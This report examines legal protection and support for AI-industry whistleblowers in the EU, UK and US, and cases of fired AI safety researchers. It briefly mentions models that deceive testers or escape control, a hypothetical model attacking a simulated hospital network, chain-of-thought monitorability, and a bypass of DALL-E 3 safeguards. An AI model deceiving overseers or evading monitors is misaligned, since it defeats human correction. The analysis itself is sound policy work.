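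The safety chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. In its examples, staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, they use the internal channels, and the company acts on what they report. Such a company also reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against workers who give authorities information they reasonably believe is true about systemic risks.

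The last example goes further than the Directive because it covers risks even when no law is broken. But it is only an example, and a signatory could argue that its culture is healthy without it. The final version is weaker than a March 2025 draft, which made non-retaliation a separate commitment. An employee cannot sue a company for ignoring the code but could report the company to the AI Office.

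### Can someone in California rely on the EU rules?

A California employee may use the AI Office's tool but will not get EU protection against retaliation, which AIWI says is for people whose contracts fall under EU law.

Using the tool could leave them worse off than reporting at home. SB 53 does not protect reports to a foreign regulator, and California's general whistleblower law would not cover a report of a breach of the AI Act alone. The federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to American officials but not foreign ones, so an employee who sent Brussels a confidential training method could face a lawsuit. AIWI suggests that some employees might qualify for protection through the SEC if the same facts show that the company misled its shareholders, but they would have to follow a separate procedure.

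Legal protection usually depends on where someone works, not where the company has its headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin. Under EU rules on employment contracts, people who habitually work there keep mandatory Irish protections even if their contracts specify California law.

### UK law

The UK left the EU's legal system before the Directive's deadline and never adopted it. Workers there rely on rules that the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 inserted into the Employment Rights Act 1996.

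These rules protect workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations (including those under foreign law), and dangers to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. UK law could therefore protect a researcher in London who reports a breach of the EU's AI Act or of SB 53.

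The worker must disclose facts and not just an opinion. "Our testing is a joke" would probably not be enough, while "we cut the cyberattack tests from four weeks to three days" probably would.

The danger must also be current, past or "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal decided that "likely" meant more probable than not. An employer could use that decision against a researcher who puts the chance of a disaster at 2 percent. The researcher could reply that the legal test is whether people are likely to be *endangered*, not whether they are likely to be hurt, and that a 2 percent risk of mass death is already a danger. I find the reply convincing, but a tribunal might not.

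UK employees have this protection from their first day, and compensation for dismissal is uncapped. But those with less than two years' service generally have to prove that the disclosure was the main reason they were dismissed, whereas an EU court would presume it. UK law also leaves out most people who are genuinely self-employed.

### Whom a London researcher can tell

A disclosure to the employer is the easiest to protect. The next easiest is one to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list. This second kind is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within the regulator's remit.

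Protection is harder to get for disclosures to anyone else, such as a journalist. Under section 43G, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. They must also have already told the employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably expect retaliation for doing so. If no prescribed person exists, a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy the evidence is also enough. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. Section 43H drops the requirement to try other routes first if the problem is "exceptionally serious", but the other conditions remain.

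The list of prescribed persons suits AI badly:

| Concern | Prescribed person |
| --- | --- |
| Unlawful use of personal data in training | Information Commissioner |
| Serious fraud against investors | Serious Fraud Office |
| Misleading claims to consumers | Competition and Markets Authority |
| A model that could help someone make a biological weapon | None obvious |
| A model that deceives its testers or escapes their control | None obvious |
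| Poor protection of model weights | None obvious, unless personal data is at risk |

The Health and Safety Executive can receive reports about dangers to the public from work activities, but local councils enforce the same law in most offices. A researcher who fears that a model could help terrorists is unlikely to think of reporting it to the council. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, but only for matters within another prescribed person's remit.

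The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, would understand the concern better than any of these. Neither it nor the EU's AI Office is known to be on the list. A researcher who contacted either would have to satisfy the same section as one who contacted a newspaper, though a tribunal would more readily accept that approaching experts in confidence was reasonable.

In the invented case of the model that broke into a replica hospital network, a London researcher whose manager insisted on releasing the model would have a good chance of protection if she took the test results to the Institute. This is because she would already have told her employer and the danger is grave. Her claim to protection would be weaker if she gave the results to a newspaper, and weaker still if she included details that helped attackers.

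Section 43J makes any contract term void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind could not use its lifetime non-disparagement clause to punish this researcher for going to the Institute if her disclosure met the conditions. The clause could still apply to a former employee who criticised a lawful military contract. Even a void clause can deter people from making disclosures, because a tribunal decides whether a disclosure was protected only after someone has made it.

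### Proposals for reform

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it explicit that workers can blow the whistle on sexual harassment, and it restricts agreements that silence them about harassment or discrimination. Neither change helps someone who wants to warn about an AI model. In January 2027, the Act is also due to cut the qualifying period for ordinary unfair dismissal claims from two years to six months, which should be more useful to AI staff because many of them are recent hires.

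During the debates on that Act, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer again argued for an independent Office of the Whistleblower. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, reintroduced a bill in March 2025 to create an AI Authority, which would be a natural addition to the list of prescribed persons. Parliament has not adopted either proposal.

Ministers could more simply add the AI Security Institute to the list by order, without a new Act. The Institute cannot stop a release, so it might have to pass a warning on to someone who can. But a researcher in London could at least take a warning there without meeting the test for going to the press.

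## Where can an AI insider take a concern?

An employee who has just seen a worrying test result may not be ready to write to a regulator. They may not know whether the danger is real, whether any law covers it or how much a dispute would cost them. Several non-profits help with these questions, usually for free. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can also talk to outside evaluators who now work inside the companies. Some insiders go to journalists.

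### Support organisations

Anyone who contacts one of these groups should first find out whether lawyer-client privilege applies. Privilege generally stops an employer from using a lawsuit to learn what a client and a lawyer told each other in confidence about legal advice. It does not make the underlying facts secret or stop the employer from searching its own computers.

AIWI's *Contact Hub* and AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* compare most of the groups an AI employee might approach:

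| Organisation | What it offers | Privilege | Known funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, formerly OAISIS) | Expert answers to anonymous questions, referrals to lawyers | No | Grants |
| Psst | Legal advice, a vault that matches similar reports, a small defence fund | Yes | Was raising money for a larger defence fund |
| The Signals Network | Lawyers, counselling, safe housing, grants | Yes | Foundations and monthly donors |
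| Whistleblower Aid | Legal representation, secure devices, help with the press | Yes | Donations, a small share of some SEC awards |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Legal advice, grants for legal costs in the US | Yes | Grants and donations |
| National Whistleblower Center | Campaigns for stronger laws, referrals to lawyers | Uncertain for a first message | Donations |

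AIWI began in early 2024 and is a project of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German non-profit. AIWI tells people who want a referral not to describe their concern, because a court could later order it to reveal the conversation.

Some of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommended grants from him of $251,000 to OAISIS, $150,000 to LASST and $548,000 to METR, though most of METR's depended on matching donations. AIWI denies any association with an AI company that would create a conflict of interest, and a donor would not normally see case files. Still, an Anthropic employee could reasonably ask about Tallinn's funding.

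Many of the dangers AI employees worry about involve no law-breaking, which limits where they can get help. Whistleblower Aid represented Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research, and about half its cases are in technology. But it does not take cases in which nobody suspects law-breaking, according to AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid*. Psst does take them, and its lawyers are licensed in California, New York and Washington, according to AIWI's *Psst*. Whistleblower Aid's lawyers are not licensed in California, so a client suing OpenAI or Anthropic there would probably need a local lawyer as well.

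The best figures on how many people use these services come from The Signals Network's *Impact Report 2025* (2026). The group received 556 requests for help in 2025, nearly four times as many as the year before, and supported 79 people, all anonymous except a former commander in a California sheriff's office. The report does not break the numbers down by industry, but according to AIWI, about a third of the group's roughly 40 cases in an earlier year were in technology. Psst received about 100 requests in its first year, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. One came from Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who is suing Meta for allegedly ignoring security flaws. Psst found him an employment lawyer at no cost to him.

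These organisations are tiny compared with the companies whose employees they advise. The Signals Network budgeted $105,000 for its whistleblower protection programme in the year to June 2026. AIWI estimates the legal fees in a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000, so that budget would cover about half the fees of one case at the top of the range, or all the fees of five at the bottom.

LASST's fund is specifically for AI safety whistleblowers. According to AIWI's *LASST*, it can pay for lawyers, court fees and technical consultants, but not for rent or counselling, and whistleblowers do not have to prove financial need. It is unclear whether the fund is still open. AIWI lists it as available, but the online directory Civic Tech Field Guide marked it inactive in April 2026 in its entry *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*. Anyone counting on the money would be safer asking whether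 it is still available before spending their own.

The National Whistleblower Center is mainly an advocacy group. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who pressed the SEC over OpenAI's contracts in 2024, helped found it, and it supports AIWI's campaign to get companies to publish their whistleblowing policies (Whistleblower-Netzwerk, 2025). For staff in London, the charity Protect is a more practical first contact. It gives free advice on UK law in about 3,000 cases a year.

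### Asking an expert without revealing a secret

Sometimes an employee needs to know whether a problem is serious before deciding whether to report it. AIWI built a service called Third Opinion for this, which it launched in December 2024. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the process:

1. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential facts and no clues to the company. AIWI suggests imagining that a knowledgeable colleague reads it and could try to work out who wrote it.
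2. Using a personal device, and preferably a public network, the employee submits the question through Tor, software that hides where a connection comes from. AIWI stores no email address, so the employee has to keep logging in to look for a reply.
3. AIWI helps to refine the question, often on an anonymous call with the camera off, and the two sides discuss which experts to approach.
4. The experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question.
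5. AIWI passes answers and follow-up questions back and forth, which can take several weeks.
6. The employee drops the matter, raises it at work or asks for an introduction to a lawyer. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

The hard part is phrasing the question without identifying the company. If a researcher asks, "Our unreleased model broke into a replica hospital network in three of ten runs. Should we release it next month?", anyone who had heard about the test would know which company it was. A safer version is, "How often would a model have to succeed at an unaided attack on a simulated network before you would expect its developer to delay a release, and what else would matter?" The researcher can then compare the answer with what they know.

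This works well when a threshold or a common practice would settle the matter, but less well when the concern depends on specific details, such as a strange pattern in one model's reasoning. A question without those details no longer describes the problem. AI safety is also a small field, and an expert may guess which company a question is about. The terms forbid experts to reveal that a question came through Third Opinion, but allow the question to inform their research.

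AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. The number of people who have used the service is not publicly known. An employee who cannot ask a useful question without revealing confidential facts should probably see a lawyer first. The lawyer may be able to consult a technical expert under privilege, which Third Opinion cannot offer.

### Holding reports until several people come forward

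Several employees may share a worry without knowing it, because each is waiting for someone else to speak. To address this, Psst opened an online vault called the Safe in January 2025. Depositors can ask to speak to a lawyer at once, store a dated record for later, or keep their report encrypted until another one matches it.

Psst leaves the company's name and the area of work unencrypted, and its lawyers look for entries that share both. They decrypt matching reports if the depositors agreed to this in advance, then contact each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless both decide to act together. Psst had received 55 deposits by the end of its first year and had found at least one match.

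Depositors have to trust the lawyers, who hold the decryption key. TIME points out that an adversary could sue Psst to get it. Psst promises to fight any such attempt, and privilege should help, but researchers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) have designed a version that would need less trust. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes a prototype called the Rendezvous Protocol:

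1. A whistleblower's device encrypts the report for a chosen recipient and tags it with a company and a type of issue, such as "AI safety".
2. The software splits the encrypted report into fragments and spreads them across independent servers.
3. The servers keep the fragments until a set number of reports with the same tags have arrived.
4. They then release the fragments to the recipient, who can read all the matching reports at the same time.

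With a threshold of three, nobody could read the first two reports until a third arrived, even if a court ordered the recipient to disclose them. An outsider could try to trigger a release with fake reports, so the lab also built ways to prove employment anonymously. In one, the employee sends a harmless-looking grocery list containing a unique code from a work email account, and the receiving server checks the signature that the company's mail system attaches automatically. But a company that learned of the trick could search its outgoing mail for grocery lists. It could also ask a loyal employee to deposit a false report as bait. That employee would learn no names, but a call from Psst about a match would reveal that somebody else had complained.

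Matching also depends on how many people use the service. Suppose ten employees know about a dangerous test result and each has an independent 10 percent chance of depositing a report. The chance that at least two deposit one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26 percent. If the service requires three reports, the chance falls to 7 percent. If only four people know and two reports are enough, the chance is about 5 percent. The most sensitive facts, which few people know, are therefore the least likely to produce a match.

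Most people who came to Psst in its first year wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. That seems sensible for anyone who fears an imminent release, since a report held until others raise similar concerns may come too late.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see a model for a few days or weeks before its release. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The next month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

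Evaluators are well placed to hear a concern because they understand the tests and can often check a claim against the company's own records. An employee can tell one of them to look at a particular training run without copying any files. Staff are supposed to talk to evaluators, so a conversation with one need not look suspicious.

Anthropic compared the METR evaluators it hosted to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. METR is a private organisation that Anthropic invited in, whereas bank examiners work for the government, and a federal law protects bank employees who tell them about possible crimes or dangers to the public.

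An American employee who confides in an evaluator probably has no specific protection. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among its recipients, and an evaluator with access like an employee's is still not an employee. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, says the company objected to his "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch and his co-authors include founders of AIWI and Psst, so they have a stake in the argument, but employees elsewhere could easily conclude from the case that confiding in evaluators is risky.

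UK law deals with this better. If an employer authorises a procedure for reporting to an outsider, the law treats a worker who follows it as having told the employer, which is the easiest kind of disclosure to protect. The EU's Whistleblower Directive similarly allows an outside body to run a company's internal reporting channel. An American developer could provide some of this protection by promising in writing that staff may tell evaluators anything relevant to their work and will not suffer for it.

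Evaluators may not be able to pass on what they hear. Ganz and Koch note that nondisclosure agreements can stop evaluators from taking an ignored concern to the company's board, a regulator or the public, and that SB 53 doesn't protect them if they do. Redactions also limit what evaluators can share. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

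For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its staff saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report, and they tried to mark where private evidence had shaped their conclusions. An employee can therefore hope that a concern will influence an evaluator's judgement, but the published review probably won't describe it.

### Leaks to journalists

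In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the story was published. Few formal reports about AI, if any, seem to have produced a visible change so quickly.

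Leaks about OpenAI's safety testing achieved less. In April 2025, nine months after The Washington Post reported on the rushed GPT-4o tests, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days with new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. It cited eight people familiar with the process. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and did not promise longer tests. Readers could not easily judge this answer, because the length of a test is a poor measure of its quality.

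In a third case, former Microsoft employees, with help from Psst, gave The Atlantic information about the company's efforts to sell AI to oil producers while it promoted AI as a way to cut carbon emissions. Psst co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that because they came forward as a group, the company could not immediately tell who had supplied the information or retaliate against any one person. One of them, Holly Alpine, spoke under her own name.

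Companies look for leakers. The Verge reported in February 2025 that Meta had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information and expected to fire more. Nothing suggests that those leaks were about safety, but such an investigation can frighten anyone who has spoken to a reporter. OpenAI reportedly inspected personal phones before the October 2026 firings. Employers also restrict who can see sensitive files, install monitoring software on staff devices and use AI to detect unusual behaviour, according to TIME. An older method is to give people slightly different versions of a document and see which one appears in the press.

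Mark MacGann gave The Guardian more than 100,000 records about Uber in 2022. In a webinar that GIJN reported on, he said this kind of leak won't happen any more, partly because employers watch their staff so closely. Gibson thinks technology companies responded to Haugen's disclosures mainly by restricting access to information and watching their staff more closely. As a result, she says, insiders now tend to know less of the whole story, often too little to justify the risk of coming forward alone.

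US law rarely protects employees who are caught leaking to the press, because neither the main whistleblower statutes nor the trade-secret immunity covers such disclosures. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers. Many states have shield laws that let reporters refuse to name a source, but these don't stop an employer from identifying the source on its own and firing them.

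Anonymity can also make a retaliation case harder to win, because an employee normally has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the disclosure. A leaker who is never identified doesn't need that protection, but one who is may wish they had first sent the same information to the attorney general, since that report might have been protected even though the leak was not.

### Leaks compared with formal reports

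Leaking to the press is usually faster than going to a regulator. A reporter can publish within days, and a company that expects bad publicity may act before the story appears, as Meta did. In Europe, an authority can take three months to tell a whistleblower what it has done. But a journalist can't order a company to delay a release, and readers may lose interest within a week. A regulator with suitable powers can demand documents and keep asking for them.

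Formal reports are more likely to be accurate than leaks to the press, at least if the people who receive them understand AI. An official can ask follow-up questions in confidence and compare the answers with company records. A good newspaper also checks its facts and asks the company for comment, but an anonymous source may disappear after sending one document. Sandrine Rigaud, an investigative journalist, said it was unfortunately rare for a source to stay, as MacGann did, and help reporters interpret his files. She also warned that AI makes convincing forgeries easier to produce. Even a genuine test result can mislead if it is leaked without an explanation of how the test was designed.

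Neither route reliably hides the source. If a report to the attorney general describes something that only five people saw, the company will know who those five are when investigators ask about it. The employee may still be able to sue if the company retaliates. A leaker has to avoid being traced through work devices, access logs and the wording of the documents, and has little legal protection after a mistake. Haugen photographed internal documents and put the pictures on Google Drive, which the Harvard technologist Latanya Sweeney criticised because it required so much trust in Google.

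The difference matters most when the evidence is itself dangerous. Publishing Meta's chatbot rules did the public no harm, because they could not help anyone attack a hospital. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen could help someone make one. Even if a journalist reports that the transcript exists without printing it, a hacker could steal the file from the newsroom's computers. An insider with that kind of concern would do better to describe the result to the press and give the transcript only to a regulator or an evaluator who can store it securely.

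## What happened to AI insiders who spoke up?

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Members of Congress have since taken up the case, but the evidence that would settle why the researchers were fired is still private.

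### The October 2026 firings

Korbak was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, so his job included talking to outsiders about an embarrassing incident. Balesni also worked on the investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their other work at OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies that they posted on October 8.

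Korbak and Balesni studied "chain-of-thought monitorability", which is how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Korbak had helped investigate why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise not to let monitorability get worse. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for pacing.

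OpenAI described the three researchers' misconduct only in general terms. It first said that an investigation had confirmed the mishandling of sensitive information and found a pattern of misconduct, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later added that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

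More specific claims reached the press later in October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The expert was apparently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose chats with the three used disappearing messages. Many people take that precaution when discussing sensitive work, but it also erases messages that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI had some reason to worry about spying, because the authorities had already arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

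The researchers were given a different set of reasons when they were fired. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes Korbak's account of a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, after which a guard took his badge and walked him out. Korbak said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received no examples and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was fired for opening an executive's email.

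OpenAI's statements about METR are hard to reconcile. The company did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune. But NPR paraphrases the company as saying that the mishandling went beyond the work with an evaluator, so some of it presumably happened during that work.

### How the three answered

On September 1, The Information published a story about a technique behind Astra that could make models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking it and say they had no motive, because the story undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. Their argument is reasonable, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of this leak.

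On METR, they write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for an unprecedented investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time. This is probably their best point, because firing someone without warning is harsh if the rule was unsettled when they broke it. But they say only that they do not "believe" they went outside the mandates of their jobs, which leaves room for OpenAI to have believed otherwise.

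Balesni says in his defence that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, kept his managers informed, and discussed his work on the cross-company commitments with board members and top executives. So he did share materials with outsiders, and the dispute must be partly about whether the edited materials were still sensitive. The managers he consulted could confirm or contradict him, but none has done so publicly.

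Wang gives the most detailed explanation. She says the executive had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't, and her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. If that is the whole story, dismissal seems far out of proportion. Her account should be easy to check, since her request to IT and her message to the executive would both have left records.

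They also mention rumours inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody raised this allegation with them before they were fired. They do not discuss the Signal chats, which the press reported only after they posted the letter.

### What followed, and what is still unknown

OpenAI replied on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the memo, the leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations to bring in outside auditors as promised, keep models monitorable and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts.

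Agreeing with the recommendations required no action from OpenAI, but in November it reached agreements with METR and three other evaluators to work inside the company. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. It did not, which counts against the theory that it wanted to shut evaluators out. It may still have wanted tighter control over which employees talked to them. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, but OpenAI has not published any.

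METR's staff know what Korbak told them, but METR declined to comment on the firings. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because METR needs OpenAI's permission to work there.

Critics emphasized the timing of the firings. Koch and his co-authors point out that Altman called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" on September 12, that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on outside evaluation two weeks later, and that the firings came two days after that. One campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) contrasted the firings with Altman's calls to slow AI development. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, though a company that wanted to punish its critics quietly would probably have avoided that week.

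Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman on October 29 tried to change that. According to Constantin, they asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. As members of the minority party, they could not compel an answer.

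The House Democrats complained that OpenAI's August 2026 reply to an earlier letter had left out two employees' warnings about poor monitoring. As of early December, no answer to the October letter has become public.

No lawsuit by the three researchers has become public. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce its investigation file, though an arbitration clause might keep the file out of public view. California's SB 53 would not protect what the researchers told METR or Greenblatt. But as safety staff they probably count as covered employees, so the law might protect a warning to managers about the danger of models that are harder to monitor.

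Without a lawsuit, the public may never learn what information OpenAI thinks the researchers shared, which written policy they broke, or whether colleagues had done the same without losing their jobs.

### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Silicon UK noted that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking.

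In a podcast interview that June, which Zvi discusses, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign espionage inadequate and had shared it with board members after a security incident. The company gave him a formal warning. The alleged leak was a separate document on preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after removing what he considered sensitive. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason he was being fired rather than just warned.

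OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure. The company also disputed his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles Balesni's. Both men admit sharing edited material with outside experts and say this was normal at OpenAI. But Aschenbrenner identified the document and the line that OpenAI objected to, so outsiders can form a view of how serious the breach was. If his account is accurate, it was minor. He later published a widely read series of essays about AI and started an investment fund, an unusual outcome for someone who was fired.

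OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, in January 2026, in a case that did not involve leaks. She had opposed an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and worried that the company could not keep it away from children. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relays The Wall Street Journal's report that the company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

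OpenAI can defend this decision without discussing adult mode. The quality of her warnings doesn't help in judging the accusation, because someone can be right about a product and still treat a colleague badly. An outsider would need to see the complaint and know when the colleague made it and how OpenAI handled similar ones. OpenAI could not publish most of that without exposing the person who complained.

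### Speaking out without leaving

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, raised safety concerns inside and outside the company while he still worked there. In December 2023 he found what he considered a way around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft also used. He told Microsoft, which sent him to OpenAI. When he got no reply, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the post, and he did.

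In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington's attorney general. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about violent and sexualised pictures that Microsoft's image tool produced from innocent requests, and gave CNBC an interview. Within days Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. His three months of using the company's internal channels had had less effect than the news story. OpenAI maintained that his technique did not bypass its safety systems, and Microsoft said employees should use its internal channels.

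His evidence was unusually easy to check because a reporter could type the same prompts and look at the pictures, which is impossible with an unreleased model.

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in had less success. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who design a monitor after an attack know what to look for, so the replay probably overstates what better monitoring would have caught at the time. The replay still suggests the warning was worth acting on. There is no public account of what happened to the two employees.

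### People who left first

Many insiders wait until they have resigned to speak up. They can no longer be fired, but confidentiality agreements still bind them, and they know less and less about what the company is doing.

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in early 2024, months before he signed the right-to-warn letter and told the Senate about the company's weak security. There is no sign that OpenAI punished him for his testimony, and Anthropic later hired him. Congress has not passed the whistleblower protections he asked for.

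Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, left in late 2024 after four years. In January 2025 he wrote on X that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. That October he published an essay in The New York Times arguing that OpenAI should not bring back erotica until it could show that it had dealt with ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health. OpenAI had just released figures on how often users showed signs of a crisis, but Adler objected that it had given no earlier figures for comparison. Beiermeister opposed the same plan while still working at OpenAI.

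Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for artificial general intelligence, announced on his blog in October 2024 that he was leaving. He wanted more freedom to publish than he had as an employee. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and added that he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. He disclosed no secrets. The company said it supported his decision to do research elsewhere, and dissolved his team. He later founded an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies.

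In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times. KFGO quotes her concern about "a potential for manipulating users". Readers could weigh her argument without confidential information.

Some former OpenAI employees have also acted together, joining academics and others in April 2025 to ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company free of its nonprofit's control. In *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, Goldman reports that they considered the plan a "palpable threat" to OpenAI's mission. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, so the letter may have helped, but many other people were also objecting. Appealing to the attorneys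 general had an advantage over most other channels because they could block the plan.

Suchir Balaji, who had worked on OpenAI's training data, left the company in August 2024. In October, he told The New York Times that OpenAI had broken copyright law. He died the following month. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and police found no evidence of foul play. His parents dispute the finding.

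### The main cases compared

| Person | When they spoke | Channel | Company's account | Person's account | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Employed, then dismissed | Managers, evaluators, later an open letter | Repeated mishandling of sensitive information | Punished for safety work, on pretexts | Fired; no known lawsuit; OpenAI kept working with METR |
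| Aschenbrenner | Employed, then dismissed | Security memo to board members | Leaked confidential information | Shared a harmless document; the memo cost him his job | Fired; started an investment fund |
| Beiermeister | Employed | Internal objections | Sexual discrimination | Accusation is false | Fired |
| Jones | Employed | Managers, officials, press | Staff should use internal channels | Those channels failed | Microsoft blocked some prompts |
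| Saunders | Departed | Open letter, Senate | Proud of its safety record | OpenAI put deployment before safety | New job; no new federal law |
| Adler | Departed | Social media, newspaper | Had improved its safeguards | Improvements unproven | Continued to publish criticism |
| Brundage | Departed | Blog | Supported his decision | Wanted independence | Founded an auditing institute |

### Why motive is hard to prove

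A company can have more than one reason for a dismissal. Managers who are tired of an employee's warnings might fire that employee for breaking a rule, when they might have forgiven the same mistake in someone they liked. The dismissal is then retaliatory even though the breach is real. Aschenbrenner describes almost exactly this situation, saying that he would have received only a warning for the leak alone.

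Safety researchers are also unusually exposed to accusations about secrets because they handle dangerous test results, consult outside experts and often work under unfinished rules. At a hypothetical company, 30 of the 100 researchers have used disappearing messages to discuss work, against company policy. If the company checks only the phones of three critics, it may find a violation on all three. Each finding would be true, but singling out the critics would still be retaliation. To detect it, someone would have to know how the company treated the other 27 violators.

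Usually only the company knows why it dismissed someone, and it may have good reasons to keep quiet. Describing a leak in detail can disclose the same information again, and publishing a personnel file can expose a complainant or invite a lawsuit. The dismissed person, in turn, might have to reveal a document to show that it was harmless, and so commit the breach they deny. Sometimes the two sides even disagree about whether there was a dismissal, as Google and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru did in 2020.

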